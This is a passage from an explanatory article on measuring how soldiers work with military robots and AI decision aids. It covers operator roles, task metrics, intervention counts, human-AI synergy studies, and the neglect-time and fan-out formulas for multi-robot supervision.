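# Measuring how well people work with military robots and AI decision aids

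## What is being evaluated: robots, decision aids and the people who use them

Armed forces use robots to carry supplies, lay obstacles, evacuate the wounded and scout ahead, and they use software, increasingly built on artificial intelligence (AI), to help commanders make decisions. In nearly all of these uses, a person steers the robot, watches over it, or decides whether to follow the software's recommendation. Evaluating such a team means finding out how well the person and the machine do the job together, and why. This work is mainly part of human factors, the study of how people use equipment, with contributions from robotics, psychology and military testing.

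Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the January figure, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were simple supply runs. Units log each successful mission to earn points that they can spend on equipment. Because the count excludes failed missions, it can't be used to calculate a success rate. It also doesn't show how many soldiers each mission required or how much of their attention it took.

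### Driving, supervising and taking advice

The simplest arrangement is remote driving, or teleoperation, in which a person makes every steering decision, usually from a camera picture. TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work* (2026) describes a robot that Ukraine's 16th Separate Support Brigade uses to build wire obstacles on open ground, where combat engineers would otherwise be exposed to fire. The robot carries coils of wire on a frame above its wheels and unspools them as it advances, while the soldiers who steer it stay under cover. A teleoperated robot does little useful work once the operator looks away or the radio link drops. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, also lists transmission delay among the factors that can distort a comparison between systems, because people plan and steer worse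 when the picture lags.

One person can also supervise many robots without steering any of them. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied this in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, using a mixed swarm of ground and air vehicles at US Army training sites. The swarm commander selects a "play", a ready-made group manoeuvre, and makes minor adjustments to it. Adams compares the job to a quarterback's in American football (quoted in engineers.scot, 2024). The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the work. IEEE Spectrum reports that in one demanding urban experiment lasting several days, the controllers were overloaded only 3 percent of the time. The number of similar robots that one person can control effectively is called the fan-out, and researchers have worked hard to predict it.

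A decision aid is software that recommends an assessment or an action to a person, who then decides. Suppose a brigade must cross a river within a day. Planning software uses reports of enemy positions, road conditions and the available bridging equipment to draft several courses of action, which are plans that set out who does what, where, when and with which means. It estimates the time and losses for each and recommends crossing at the southern ford. The commander may adopt the plan, alter it or use one from the staff instead. The software moves nothing itself, so its recommendations help or do harm only if the commander acts on them.

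### Supervisory control and levels of autonomy

The swarm commander's job is an example of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and steps in from time to time while a machine does the continuous control. *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, by Donmez, Pina and Cummings, uses a definition based on who or what closes the control loop, the cycle of sensing what is happening, comparing it with the goal and acting on the difference. In teleoperation, the operator closes the loop, for example by steering right after seeing the robot drift left. In supervisory control, a computer closes it by reading the sensors and moving the wheels itself. The person works in a slower outer loop, reading the displays, recognising a problem, deciding what to do and entering a new instruction.

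*Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (UA.News, 2026) describes a mission in which soldiers of Ukraine's "Lava" Unmanned Systems Regiment supervised a robot instead of driving it. They first scanned the route with a laser sensor and built a three-dimensional model of it. The robot then drove nearly 20 kilometres along the route without intervention. The soldiers say this lets operators look out for mines and for ambushes by small attack drones. Operators still have plenty to do, but a test of driving skill would miss most of it.

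Robots can operate at different levels of autonomy, from full remote driving through intermediate settings to full independence. Yanco and Drury's *Rescuing Interfaces* describes a robot from the American rescue-robot contests of 2002 and 2003 whose operator could choose among four levels on a touch screen. In "tele" mode, the operator did all the driving. In "safe" mode, the operator still drove, but the robot used its sensors to avoid collisions. In "shared" mode, the operator indicated a direction and the robot found its own way. In "auto" mode, the robot drove itself. Because the level can change during a mission, an evaluator who records only "semi-autonomous vehicle" won't know which mode was on when something went wrong. Decision aids also have levels. A program may only display information, list options, recommend one of them, or act by itself unless a person vetoes the action in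 time.

Giving a robot more autonomy often does not make the person's job easier. In *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*, a 2002 paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Scholtz raises the problem of the person who is "out of the loop". Someone who has only been watching must notice that something is wrong, work out what the robot has been doing, and then intervene, perhaps within seconds. Donmez and colleagues observe that people are naturally poor monitors, and in most fields the events that matter are so rare that an operator can go an entire career without meeting one. This rarity also makes evaluation harder, because a trial with a realistic number of emergencies will usually contain too few to analyse.

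### The people around the robot

Scholtz began with three human roles: supervisor, operator and peer. Scholtz then split the operator role into operator and mechanic, and the peer role into teammate and bystander. Steinfeld and colleagues call the teammate a "peer", which gives the usual list of five. The table follows Scholtz and Bahrami's descriptions in *Human-Robot Interaction*.

| Role | What the person does | What the person needs to know |
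|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Oversees a number of robots; helps a robot in trouble or assigns an operator to it | The situation in the area and the progress of the task |
| Operator | Sets waypoints, drives the robot when necessary, changes its programming | The robot's current mode, the condition of its sensors, obstacles close by |
| Mechanic | Fixes hardware and sensors and checks that the repair worked | Records of the robot's past behaviour |
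| Peer | Works with the robot on a shared task | Whether the robot has registered a command and can carry it out |
| Bystander | Shares a space with the robot, without training | What the robot can do and what it is doing |

Bystanders also matter in military settings, as a rescue in April 2026 shows. Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian unit sent a ground robot to fetch a 77-year-old woman who was walking out of the contested zone near Lyman. She had no training and no display, so the words "Grandma, get on!", which an operator had painted on a blanket across the machine, had to serve as the interface.

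The measures that make sense also depend on a person's role. Supervisors, operators, mechanics and peers all have tasks, so an evaluator can record how much of the task they complete, how long they take and how satisfied they are. Bystanders have no task, so Scholtz and Bahrami tested whether people could predict a robot's behaviour. They let 20 students play for ten minutes with a robot dog, Sony's AIBO. For half of the students, each command always produced the same action, while for the others the dog's program picked an action at random from a small set. Afterwards the students had to say what each command did. Those whose dog acted randomly were reluctant to call its behaviour random, and some participants blamed themselves for failing to work it out. This was a small trial of a method on science students, so it supports few general conclusions, but it suggests that asking people whether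 they understand a robot is a poor substitute for testing them.

Military teams divide the work in their own ways. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a swarm team in DARPA's OFFSET programme with five roles: a commander who sets objectives and turns them into a plan but does not directly command the swarm, an operator who reports intelligence and makes tactical recommendations, a "health engineer", a field operations officer, and field support staff. A claim that one person controls a swarm therefore means little without a description of the rest of the team in the field.

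Scholtz devised the roles with robots in mind, and none of them fits the commander at the river well. The closest is the supervisor, but a supervisor corrects a machine that is already acting, while the commander decides whether to act at all.

### Metrics, measures and some shared terms

Donmez and colleagues distinguish metrics from measures. A metric is the quality a researcher wants to know about, such as workload, and a measure is a way of quantifying it, such as a questionnaire score. One metric can have several measures, which may disagree. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its metric, and a measure can easily lack it. For example, researchers have used the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat, to measure workload. But stress also makes people sweat, so a rise in conductance cannot by itself show that workload has increased. Many authors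 use "metric" and "measure" loosely. The "performance metric" of the rescue-robot contests, for instance, is a scoring formula, which makes it a measure in the terms used here.

Two of the four metrics that recur in the field are workload and situation awareness. Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. The same robot may overload a recruit and leave an experienced operator with time to spare. Situation awareness is perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Scholtz gives the example of a driver who sees the cars nearby, understands that one has changed speed, and expects from its turn signal that it will move into the next lane.

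Trust is a person's attitude that a machine will help achieve a goal under uncertainty. Reliance is whether the person uses, follows, overrides or ignores the machine. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A commander may distrust the planning software but follow its plan because there is no time to draw up another, or trust the software but overrule it because of a superior's order. An evaluator therefore cannot infer trust from behaviour, or behaviour from a trust questionnaire.

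### How the subject arose

In 2000 NIST, the US government's measurement agency, started a series of workshops called Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems, or PerMIS. The first, the *2000 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'00) Workshop*, was meant to discuss how to measure performance, how to evaluate intelligence and how to relate the two, according to its programme. These aims did not mention the human user. At the same meeting, however, Jacoff, Messina and Evans (2000) presented a reconfigurable test course for search-and-rescue robots, and counted high-level interaction between robots and humans among the challenges of evaluating robots on it.

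*Evolution of a Performance Metric for Urban Search and Rescue Robots* (Jacoff, Weiss and Messina, 2003) describes the set of standard arenas that grew out of this idea. Yellow, orange and red sections imitated buildings in worsening states of collapse. The victims were clothed mannequins that gave off body heat and sometimes moved, moaned or emitted carbon dioxide. Teams had twenty minutes per mission to find and map the victims, and the scoring rewarded teams that used fewer operators. The team from Brno University of Technology that won the 2003 world contest in Padua still relied on a human operator, who drove with a joystick and wore head-tracking goggles that turned the robot's cameras to match the operator's head movements. Jacoff and colleagues credit this arrangement with superior awareness of the robot's surroundings.

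The contests were useful for studying operators because different teams did the same task under the same conditions with different interfaces. Yanco and Drury studied the American contests from 2002 to 2004, filming the screens and following the robots with a camera. In the first year they classified every second of each run by what the operator was doing, but they learned most from the moments when something went wrong. From 2003 they concentrated on these critical incidents and tied each to a loss of awareness of where the robot was, what state it was in or what it was doing.

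Nobody had a way to compare one project's findings with another's. In 2006, Steinfeld and colleagues, who included people from NASA, NIST and the US Naval Research Laboratory, attributed this to each project fitting its measures to its own application. They proposed a set of common metrics but conceded that perhaps no set could cover every use of robots. In a paper for the 2008 PerMIS workshop, Donmez and colleagues still found many researchers choosing metrics based on past experience. Others collected as many measures as they could, which costs money and makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance.

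### Why the robot's performance does not settle the matter

Engineers know how to test a robot on its own. In 2002 and 2003 the US Army Research Laboratory ran an unmanned ground vehicle through 646 missions over some 560 kilometres of vegetated, arid and urban terrain, with random starting points, directions and distances. The main measures, according to Madhavan and Messina in *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS) 2006 Workshop*, are whether the vehicle completed the mission and for how much of the distance and time it drove itself. These measures are good for judging whether a navigation system is mature, but they don't show how much of a soldier's attention the vehicle takes. If a vehicle's driving were 95 percent autonomous, for example, the rest could be one long interruption that a soldier handles when convenient, or fifty short ones that keep the soldier watching a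 screen instead of watching for the enemy.

A team can also fail when every component works. At the 2002 contest, Yanco and Drury observed an operator who drove the robot for several minutes with its camera off-centre because the interface didn't show which way the camera was pointing. Bench tests of the camera or the wheels would not have found this fault.

Mission results can make a design look better than it is. Donmez and colleagues point out that people adapt to bad design and make up for it, so a mission can succeed despite a poor process. The designer then doesn't learn about the flaw, and a more tired or less skilled crew may not be able to compensate for it.

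Evaluators have a clear starting point when they measure how well a robot follows a route. They know where it was supposed to go, can see within minutes or hours whether it got there, and can send it over the same ground again. Steinfeld and colleagues suggest measures such as the share of navigation tasks completed, the deviation from the planned path and the time taken.

None of this is available for the decision at the river. The brigade crosses once, at one place, and nobody sees what would have happened at the other. The enemy reacts, and the weather may matter more than the plan. The commander has to trade off speed, casualties and ammunition, and two competent officers may weigh them differently without either being wrong. If the crossing succeeds, the commander may have chosen well, or may have followed poor advice and been lucky. A fair score has to be based on what the commander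 could have known at the time, so before judging the choice, the evaluator must reconstruct the information available, including what the software displayed and what it left out.

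## Scoring the mission and the team's work

How to score a team depends on what it has to do. Steinfeld and colleagues divide the work of mobile robots into five types of task. People and robots can split the work in each type in any proportion, so an evaluator can use the same measures for a robot that someone drives and one that drives itself.

| Task type | What the team has to do | Possible measures |
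|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Get the robot from one place to another | Share of runs completed, area covered, time needed to free the robot from an obstacle |
| Perception | Find and identify things through the robot's sensors | Share of targets detected, wrong identifications, time to confirm a target |
| Management | Coordinate people and robots and notice who needs help | Fan-out, time to respond to a robot in trouble, whether the robot was in the right autonomy mode |
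| Manipulation | Grip, push, lift or drop things | Unintended collisions, mental effort of relating the camera picture to the controls |
| Social | Deal with people | Whether people cooperate, how long the robot holds their attention |

Most missions combine several types of task, and even measures of a single task can conflict. For example, the operator of a robot arm can either steer the gripper and let the computer work out the joint movements, or move each joint separately. Steering the gripper can be faster, but it may cause more collisions in a confined space because the operator loses track of the arm's elbow. In bomb disposal, an evaluator who recorded only completion time might choose the more dangerous design.

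Steinfeld and colleagues add measures that apply to any task. The measures for the whole system are effectiveness, efficiency, ratings by the people involved, and how well person and robot share the initiative, for instance how many of the robot's interruptions the operator considered unimportant. The measures for the operator are situation awareness, workload and the accuracy of the operator's mental model of how the machine works. The measures for the robot are its awareness of its own limits, its awareness of people and its autonomy. The system ratings should come from everyone the mission affects. If a rescue robot finds a victim quickly but sends the medics the wrong information, the operator may be satisfied while the medics are not.

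### Counting the operator's help

An intervention is any unplanned contact between operator and robot. The simplest measure of how much help a robot needs is the number of interventions per hour. Another is the ratio of the operator's time to the robot's. If an operator spends 5 minutes entering a route and the robot then drives for an hour, the ratio is 1:12.

Neither the ratio nor the number of interventions per hour is enough on its own. A second robot that stops ten times an hour and needs 30 seconds of help each time also has a ratio of 1:12, but it requires ten interventions an hour while the first requires none. Neither measure includes the time an operator spends watching a robot that turns out not to need help.

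When a robot needs help, how long it waits can decide whether the mission succeeds. Steinfeld and colleagues split this intervention response time into four parts: delivering the robot's request, noticing it, understanding the situation and planning what to do, and carrying out the plan. Suppose a robot stuck in a rut waits 60 seconds, with 5 spent on the radio link, 30 on noticing the alert, 20 on understanding and planning, and 5 on sending the command. Unlike the total, this breakdown shows the designer that a better alert could save up to 30 seconds, while a better radio could save at most 5.

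The result also depends on when the clock starts. Steinfeld and colleagues allow it to start either when the robot sends a request or when the operator recognises the problem. Using the later start reduces the same robot's measured time from 60 seconds to 25. A robot that doesn't detect that it is stuck never sends a request, so an evaluator who times only requests will miss the worst delays.

### The 80 percent rule

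Steinfeld and colleagues define effectiveness as the percentage of the mission that the team accomplished with the autonomy the designers intended. For example, if a robot designed to be fully autonomous completes its task but needs a person to intervene 20 percent of the time, it is only 80 percent effective. This measure shows when a robot's success depended on its operator, but it has several faults as a general score.

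It is unclear what the 20 percent is a share of. For example, two robots might each make ten one-hour supply runs. One needs 12 minutes of help on every run, while the other completes eight runs alone and needs a driver throughout the other two. Both need help for 20 percent of the time, so both score 80 percent. If the evaluator counts runs completed without help, the second robot still scores 80 percent, but the first scores zero.

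The rule also measures how closely a robot matches its specification rather than how well it performs the mission. Both robots delivered every load, which is what the receiving soldiers care about. If the manufacturer relabelled the first robot as "supervised", with 12 minutes of help per hour as part of the design, its score would rise to 100 percent without any change to the machine.

Finally, the percentage doesn't show who started the intervention or why. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues distinguish help that the robot requests from help that a person imposes, for instance to prevent a collision. Where safety is critical, they take a larger share of human-initiated takeovers as a sign of poorer performance. A robot that stops at a ditch and asks for help is better than one whose operator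 has to stop it from driving in, even if both interventions take the same amount of time. A nervous operator who takes over unnecessarily can also lower the score of a good robot. It is therefore safer to report the mission result, the share of time the robot worked alone, and the number and origin of interventions as separate figures.

### Performance and effectiveness

Military evaluators distinguish measures of performance, which describe how a team works, from measures of effectiveness, which describe what it achieves. For a supply robot, speed and response time are measures of performance, and the share of loads that reach the front in time is a measure of effectiveness.

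The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a similar division in American testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its contract requirements, while operational testing checks whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it in the planned environment. A system can pass one and fail the other. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its operational performance (CNAS, 2025).

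The reverse problem, a good result from a poor process, is harder to notice because people rarely investigate a success. In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) consider a trial in which workload is high, attention is badly divided and situation awareness is low, yet the mission goes well. They conclude that either the system is very robust or, more likely, something is wrong with the measurements. But the operators may also have made up for a poor design, as Donmez and colleagues warned. Pina and colleagues also note that workload measures can reveal bottlenecks where performance could have broken down but didn't. An evaluator could test these explanations by repeating the mission with more robots or a tired crew to see whether the result holds.

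Effectiveness scores also reflect judgements about what matters. In an experiment by Crandall and Cummings, which Pina and colleagues describe, participants used several robots to remove objects from a maze and had to get the robots out before time ran out. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. A participant who collected twelve objects and lost two robots would tie with one who collected ten and lost none. Counting a robot as equal to one object may make sense for cheap machines carrying ammunition, but not for a robot carrying a casualty. Evaluators should report the parts of such a score as well as the total.

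### Frameworks that look beyond the result

Pina and colleagues built on Steinfeld's scheme but found gaps in it. It had no measures of how well people work with each other or robots with each other, and it placed trust among the measures for social tasks instead of among those for every operator. They proposed five classes of metric:

- **Mission effectiveness:** how far the team achieved its goals, in terms of time, errors or coverage.
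- **Behaviour of the autonomous platform:** how usable, accurate, reliable and independent the machine is.
- **Human behaviour:** how people divide their attention, recognise problems, decide and act.
- **Precursors of human behaviour:** the mental and physical states behind people's actions, such as workload, situation awareness and fatigue.
- **Collaboration:** how well people and machines work together, people with people, and machines with machines.

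As a rule of thumb, they recommend using at least one metric from each class. When they checked their own laboratory's experiments against the list, they found that the lab had regularly measured mission effectiveness, reaction times and decision accuracy. It had neglected attention and collaboration, although it specialised in supervisory control, and had often collected several measures that largely repeated one another.

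The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government, arranges the measures differently. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) separates capabilities, interactions and performance outcomes, and applies all three to the human, the machine and the team. Capabilities are what the team brings to the test, interactions are how its members work together during it, and outcomes are the results. "Performance" here refers to the outcome, but a "measure of performance" usually describes the process, so readers have to check which meaning a test report uses.

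Wojton and colleagues give the example of a search for survivors in a collapsed building. A drone finds a survivor and alerts a ground robot, which pulls the person out and takes them to a medic. Suppose a badly injured survivor reaches the medic too late. The problem may have been capability, if the drone's sensors were too weak, or interaction, if the drone found the survivor in good time but the robot was busy with someone less badly hurt. Testing the drone, the robot and the medic separately would not reveal the interaction problem. Wojton and colleagues also point out that the team can succeed even when the human or the machine does poorly.

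They use the word "team" only when the human and machine pursue the same goal, coordinate their actions and both affect the situation. A machine that needs direct instructions and only completes assigned functions is a tool, and they consider existing methods good enough for people using tools. The Ukrainian wire-laying robot is a tool by this definition. The boundary is less clear for a robot that follows a planned route alone and calls for help when it gets stuck.

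Official test rules have taken up some of these ideas. Under the US Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024), operational testers evaluate how often a system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. They also evaluate "workload", which in the manual means the amount of work the system can handle, not the demand on a person. According to DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the department's measures for human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature.

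The commander's planning software at the river could fall outside both documents. The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, and the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or plans.

### Scoring a robot's judgement of its own ability

A robot that can tell when a task is beyond it needs less supervision. Norton and colleagues call this proficiency self-assessment: the robot predicts or measures how well it can do a task in particular conditions, within a time limit and against a given standard. It can do so before, during or after the task. They divide the process into four stages: the robot assesses itself, the robot communicates the result, the person interprets it, and the robot registers the person's response. In their example, a robot about to lift a bin of screws warns that it will probably drop the bin, and the person asks why. An evaluator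 can check separately whether the warning was correct and whether the person understood it.

Evaluators can score a robot's judgement by letting it refuse tasks and plotting its success rate on the tasks it accepts against the share it refuses. Suppose a robot would succeed in 80 out of 100 lifts. It refuses the 20 it rates as riskiest, 14 of which would have failed. It then succeeds in 74 of the remaining 80 lifts, or 92.5 percent. If it had refused 20 at random, its success rate would on average have stayed at 80 percent, so the difference shows that it identifies risky lifts better than chance. A high success rate alone can mislead, because a robot can achieve one by refusing nearly every task. The full curve shows how much work the robot gives up for each gain in reliability.

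Other measures compare predicted with actual completion time, or record how far in advance the robot predicts a failure, which Norton and colleagues call forecasting time. Forecasting time is most useful when compared with intervention response time. If operators typically need 60 seconds to respond, a warning 20 seconds before the robot tips over comes too late, even if it is accurate. Many of these measures are still proposals, and Norton and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have not yet robustly validated some of them.

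### Person alone, machine alone, both together

None of the measures so far shows whether the team was worth forming. To find out, an evaluator has to test the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task. If the team does better than the person alone, the machine has helped, which researchers call human augmentation. If the team also does better than the machine alone, there is synergy.

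Synergy means that a team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone, which is a harder test than outperforming the person. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with an AI adviser. But the AI alone did better than the team, at 73 percent. In a second task, classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent alone and people scored 81 percent, but together they reached 90 percent.

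*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses this pair of results to illustrate a pattern found across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To combine results from different tasks, the paper converts 370 of them into a standard unit, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. On average, human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.23.

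Results differed widely depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the team beat them by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. On tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. On tasks that involved creating something, the average difference was positive but too uncertain to count as a gain.

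Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, asked the same questions about generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. They obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers, and their overall findings were similar to the earlier ones. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better member by 0.35, or by 0.20 when the researchers left out the most unusual experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI alone, so most researchers had shown that AI helped people but had not checked whether adding a person improved on the AI.

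Results varied so widely between experiments that neither average can predict how a particular brigade staff would do with a particular program. The averages are a good reason to include the machine-alone condition in a trial, but they can't predict its result either.

Military trials cannot always test the human alone, the machine alone and the two together. The law or the rules of engagement may forbid the machine to act alone, and it would be unreasonable to send engineers to lay wire under fire just for comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation, meaning that the team outperforms the human alone, as a useful standard where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as "better". A remotely driven robot may lay wire more slowly than engineers and still be preferable because it keeps them under cover.

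### When teams beat their best member

A team of a person and a machine can beat both its members only if it settles their disagreements well. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved this for yes-or-no decisions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. The proof assumes that the team adopts any answer its members agree on, so it can gain or lose only where they disagree. The team then beats both members exactly when the person is right in most of the disagreements where the team follows the person, and the machine is right in most of those where the team follows the machine.

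They illustrated the result with seven medical studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. In a study of knee scans, radiologists who disagreed with a simulated AI kept their own view correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. They switched to the AI's view correctly 46 times and wrongly 21 times. The switching helped them, but their stubbornness cost more than it gained. Their final accuracy was 77 percent, against 76 percent for their unaided diagnoses and 80 percent for the AI. In a study of bowel examinations with a real AI tool, endoscopists kept their own view correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times, and switched correctly 827 times and wrongly 540 times. They reached 80 percent, when they had scored 77 percent alone and the AI 73 percent. (In both studies a few final decisions contradicted a shared answer, too few to change the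 outcome.)

Teams outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the clinicians in those four studies deferred to the AI too little. In each study, they kept their own view in at least two-thirds of the disagreements, and they were wrong more often than right when they did so. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the pattern as a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. When a team fails to outperform both of its members, an evaluator can't tell from that result alone what kind of mistake people are making.

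How the work is organised may matter as much as whether the person or the AI is more accurate. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such comparisons between studies cannot establish the cause. At the river, the software might calculate march times and bridge loads while the staff judge what the enemy will do, instead of each producing a complete plan for the commander to choose between.

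Practice may help as well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants typically had one session, about 30 decisions and no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers afterwards. Where the AI explained its advice but participants got no such feedback, teams fell short of their better member by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, teams outperformed their better member by 0.30, though the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. No experiment compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't, so the difference may have other causes. Still, a trial with newcomers who never learn whether they were right may underestimate what an experienced team could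 do.

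## Measuring the attention a robot needs and how many one person can control

Comparing a team with its members shows whether the machine helped, but not how much of the person's attention it took. That attention matters because a soldier also has to watch for the enemy, and it determines how many robots the soldier can control. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed linked measures of this demand. Most of them follow from how long a robot can do without a person and how much effort the person needs to get it going again.

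### Neglect time and interaction effort

Most robots do worse the longer a person leaves them alone. Olsen and Goodrich's example is a simulated robot that drives in the direction its user chooses until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. Just after an instruction, it heads for its target at full speed. The more time passes, the more likely it is to have hit something, so its average rate of progress over many runs declines. Neglect time (NT) is how long that rate takes to fall below a level the evaluator considers acceptable. NT is shorter when there are more obstacles and longer when the robot can find its own way round a tree.

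A robot's measured neglect time depends on the level of performance the evaluator considers acceptable. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005), 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints was still making progress at about 40 percent of the best possible rate. Robots that the students steered by joystick, or instructed one junction at a time, had dropped to zero or close to it. An evaluator who requires 30 percent would therefore give the waypoint robot a neglect time of more than 30 seconds, while one who requires 50 percent would give it less. The waypoint method lost some of its advantage with a real robot in a condemned building because the robot misjudged its own position.

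Interaction effort (IE) is the effort it takes a person to attend to a robot and instruct it. Evaluators often estimate it as a time, but the operator spends much of that time thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide IE into choosing which robot to help, working out that robot's situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan through the controls. A log of clicks and joystick movements captures little beyond the last part.

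A design that lengthens neglect time can still leave the operator worse off. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take the operator more time than the robot's independence saved.

### Attention demand, free time and fan-out

An operator who keeps one robot going alternates between attending to it, for a time IE, and leaving it alone, for a time NT. The share of each cycle that the robot takes up is its attention demand:

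attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

The remainder is the operator's free time:

free time = 1 − attention demand

If every robot takes the same share, the number of robots that fit into all of the operator's time is one divided by that share. This is the fan-out:

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IE + NT) / IE = NT / IE + 1

Suppose a supply robot can drive for 40 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 10 seconds. Its attention demand is 10/(40 + 10) = 0.2, so the operator's free time is 0.8 and the fan-out is 5. While the first robot drives alone for 40 seconds, the operator can attend to four others for 10 seconds each. Crandall and colleagues explain that the "plus one" in the formula counts the first robot.

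Interaction effort is hard to time, but the equations can be rearranged to calculate it from neglect time and free time. If neglect time is 40 seconds and free time is 0.8, interaction effort is 40 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 10 seconds. To estimate free time, Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving the operator a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measuring how much they complete. An arithmetic score is not a share of time, so the resulting estimate of interaction effort can be used to tell which of two interfaces takes less effort, but not how many seconds either one takes.

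The simple formula treats interaction effort as fixed, although Olsen and Goodrich expected it to grow with the number of robots. An operator with more robots has to choose among them and remember more situations. Suppose each robot after the first adds one second to the 10 seconds of effort in the example. With four robots, each interaction takes 13 seconds and the formula gives a limit of 4.1 robots, so the operator can just manage. With five, each interaction takes 14 seconds and the limit falls to 3.9, so the operator cannot manage them all.

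A higher fan-out also does not guarantee that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. If halving the speed of the supply robots doubled their neglect time to 80 seconds, the fan-out would rise from 5 to 9. But nine robots at half speed cover only as much ground as four and a half at full speed, so the mission would go slightly worse than with five at full speed.

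For teams of different robots, Crandall and colleagues instead check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to the others. For example, one robot might need 20 seconds of help every few minutes, while another needs only 5 seconds of help but can be left alone for only 15. Together they take up little more than a third of the operator's time, but whenever the operator spends 20 seconds on the first, the second robot's performance falls below the acceptable level.

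### Time spent waiting

Two robots may need help at the same moment, and then one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IE + WT) + 1

If each supply robot waits 10 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls from 5 to 40/20 + 1, or 3.

Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three reasons a robot waits. It waits while the operator works out a solution and enters it, which they count as part of the interaction. It waits in a queue while the operator helps another robot. It also waits when the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

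They measured all three with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Each participant used one of four planning displays in two half-hour sessions, one quieter and one busier. The simplest display was a table of times, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

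Unnoticed problems caused the longest waits, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 seconds for queues. They made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones. In the busier sessions, including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36 percent, with the most automated display, and 67 percent. When the workload was heavy, operators using a display that recommended schedule changes became absorbed in solving predicted bottlenecks and lost track of what the drones were doing. Only three people used each display, so the comparison between displays is weak, but unnoticed problems were important with all of them.

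The revised formula works better as a penalty for waiting than as a count of the robots that fit into the operator's time. When a robot waits in a queue, the operator is busy with another robot, and the original formula has already counted that work. The waiting times also came from sessions with four drones, and queues would probably be shorter with two drones and longer with eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as an upper limit.

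Even without queues, the original fan-out is too high for practical use because it leaves the operator no free time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. At that limit, the operator of the supply robots could handle three instead of five.

### Racing robots through mazes

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested whether the fan-out equation holds. They first measured neglect time without a user, by placing simulated robots at random points and timing how long they kept going. These times were too long to match what happened with real users, who redirected robots early when they saw a dead end coming and gave them short, safe goals when they didn't trust the robots to handle obstacles.

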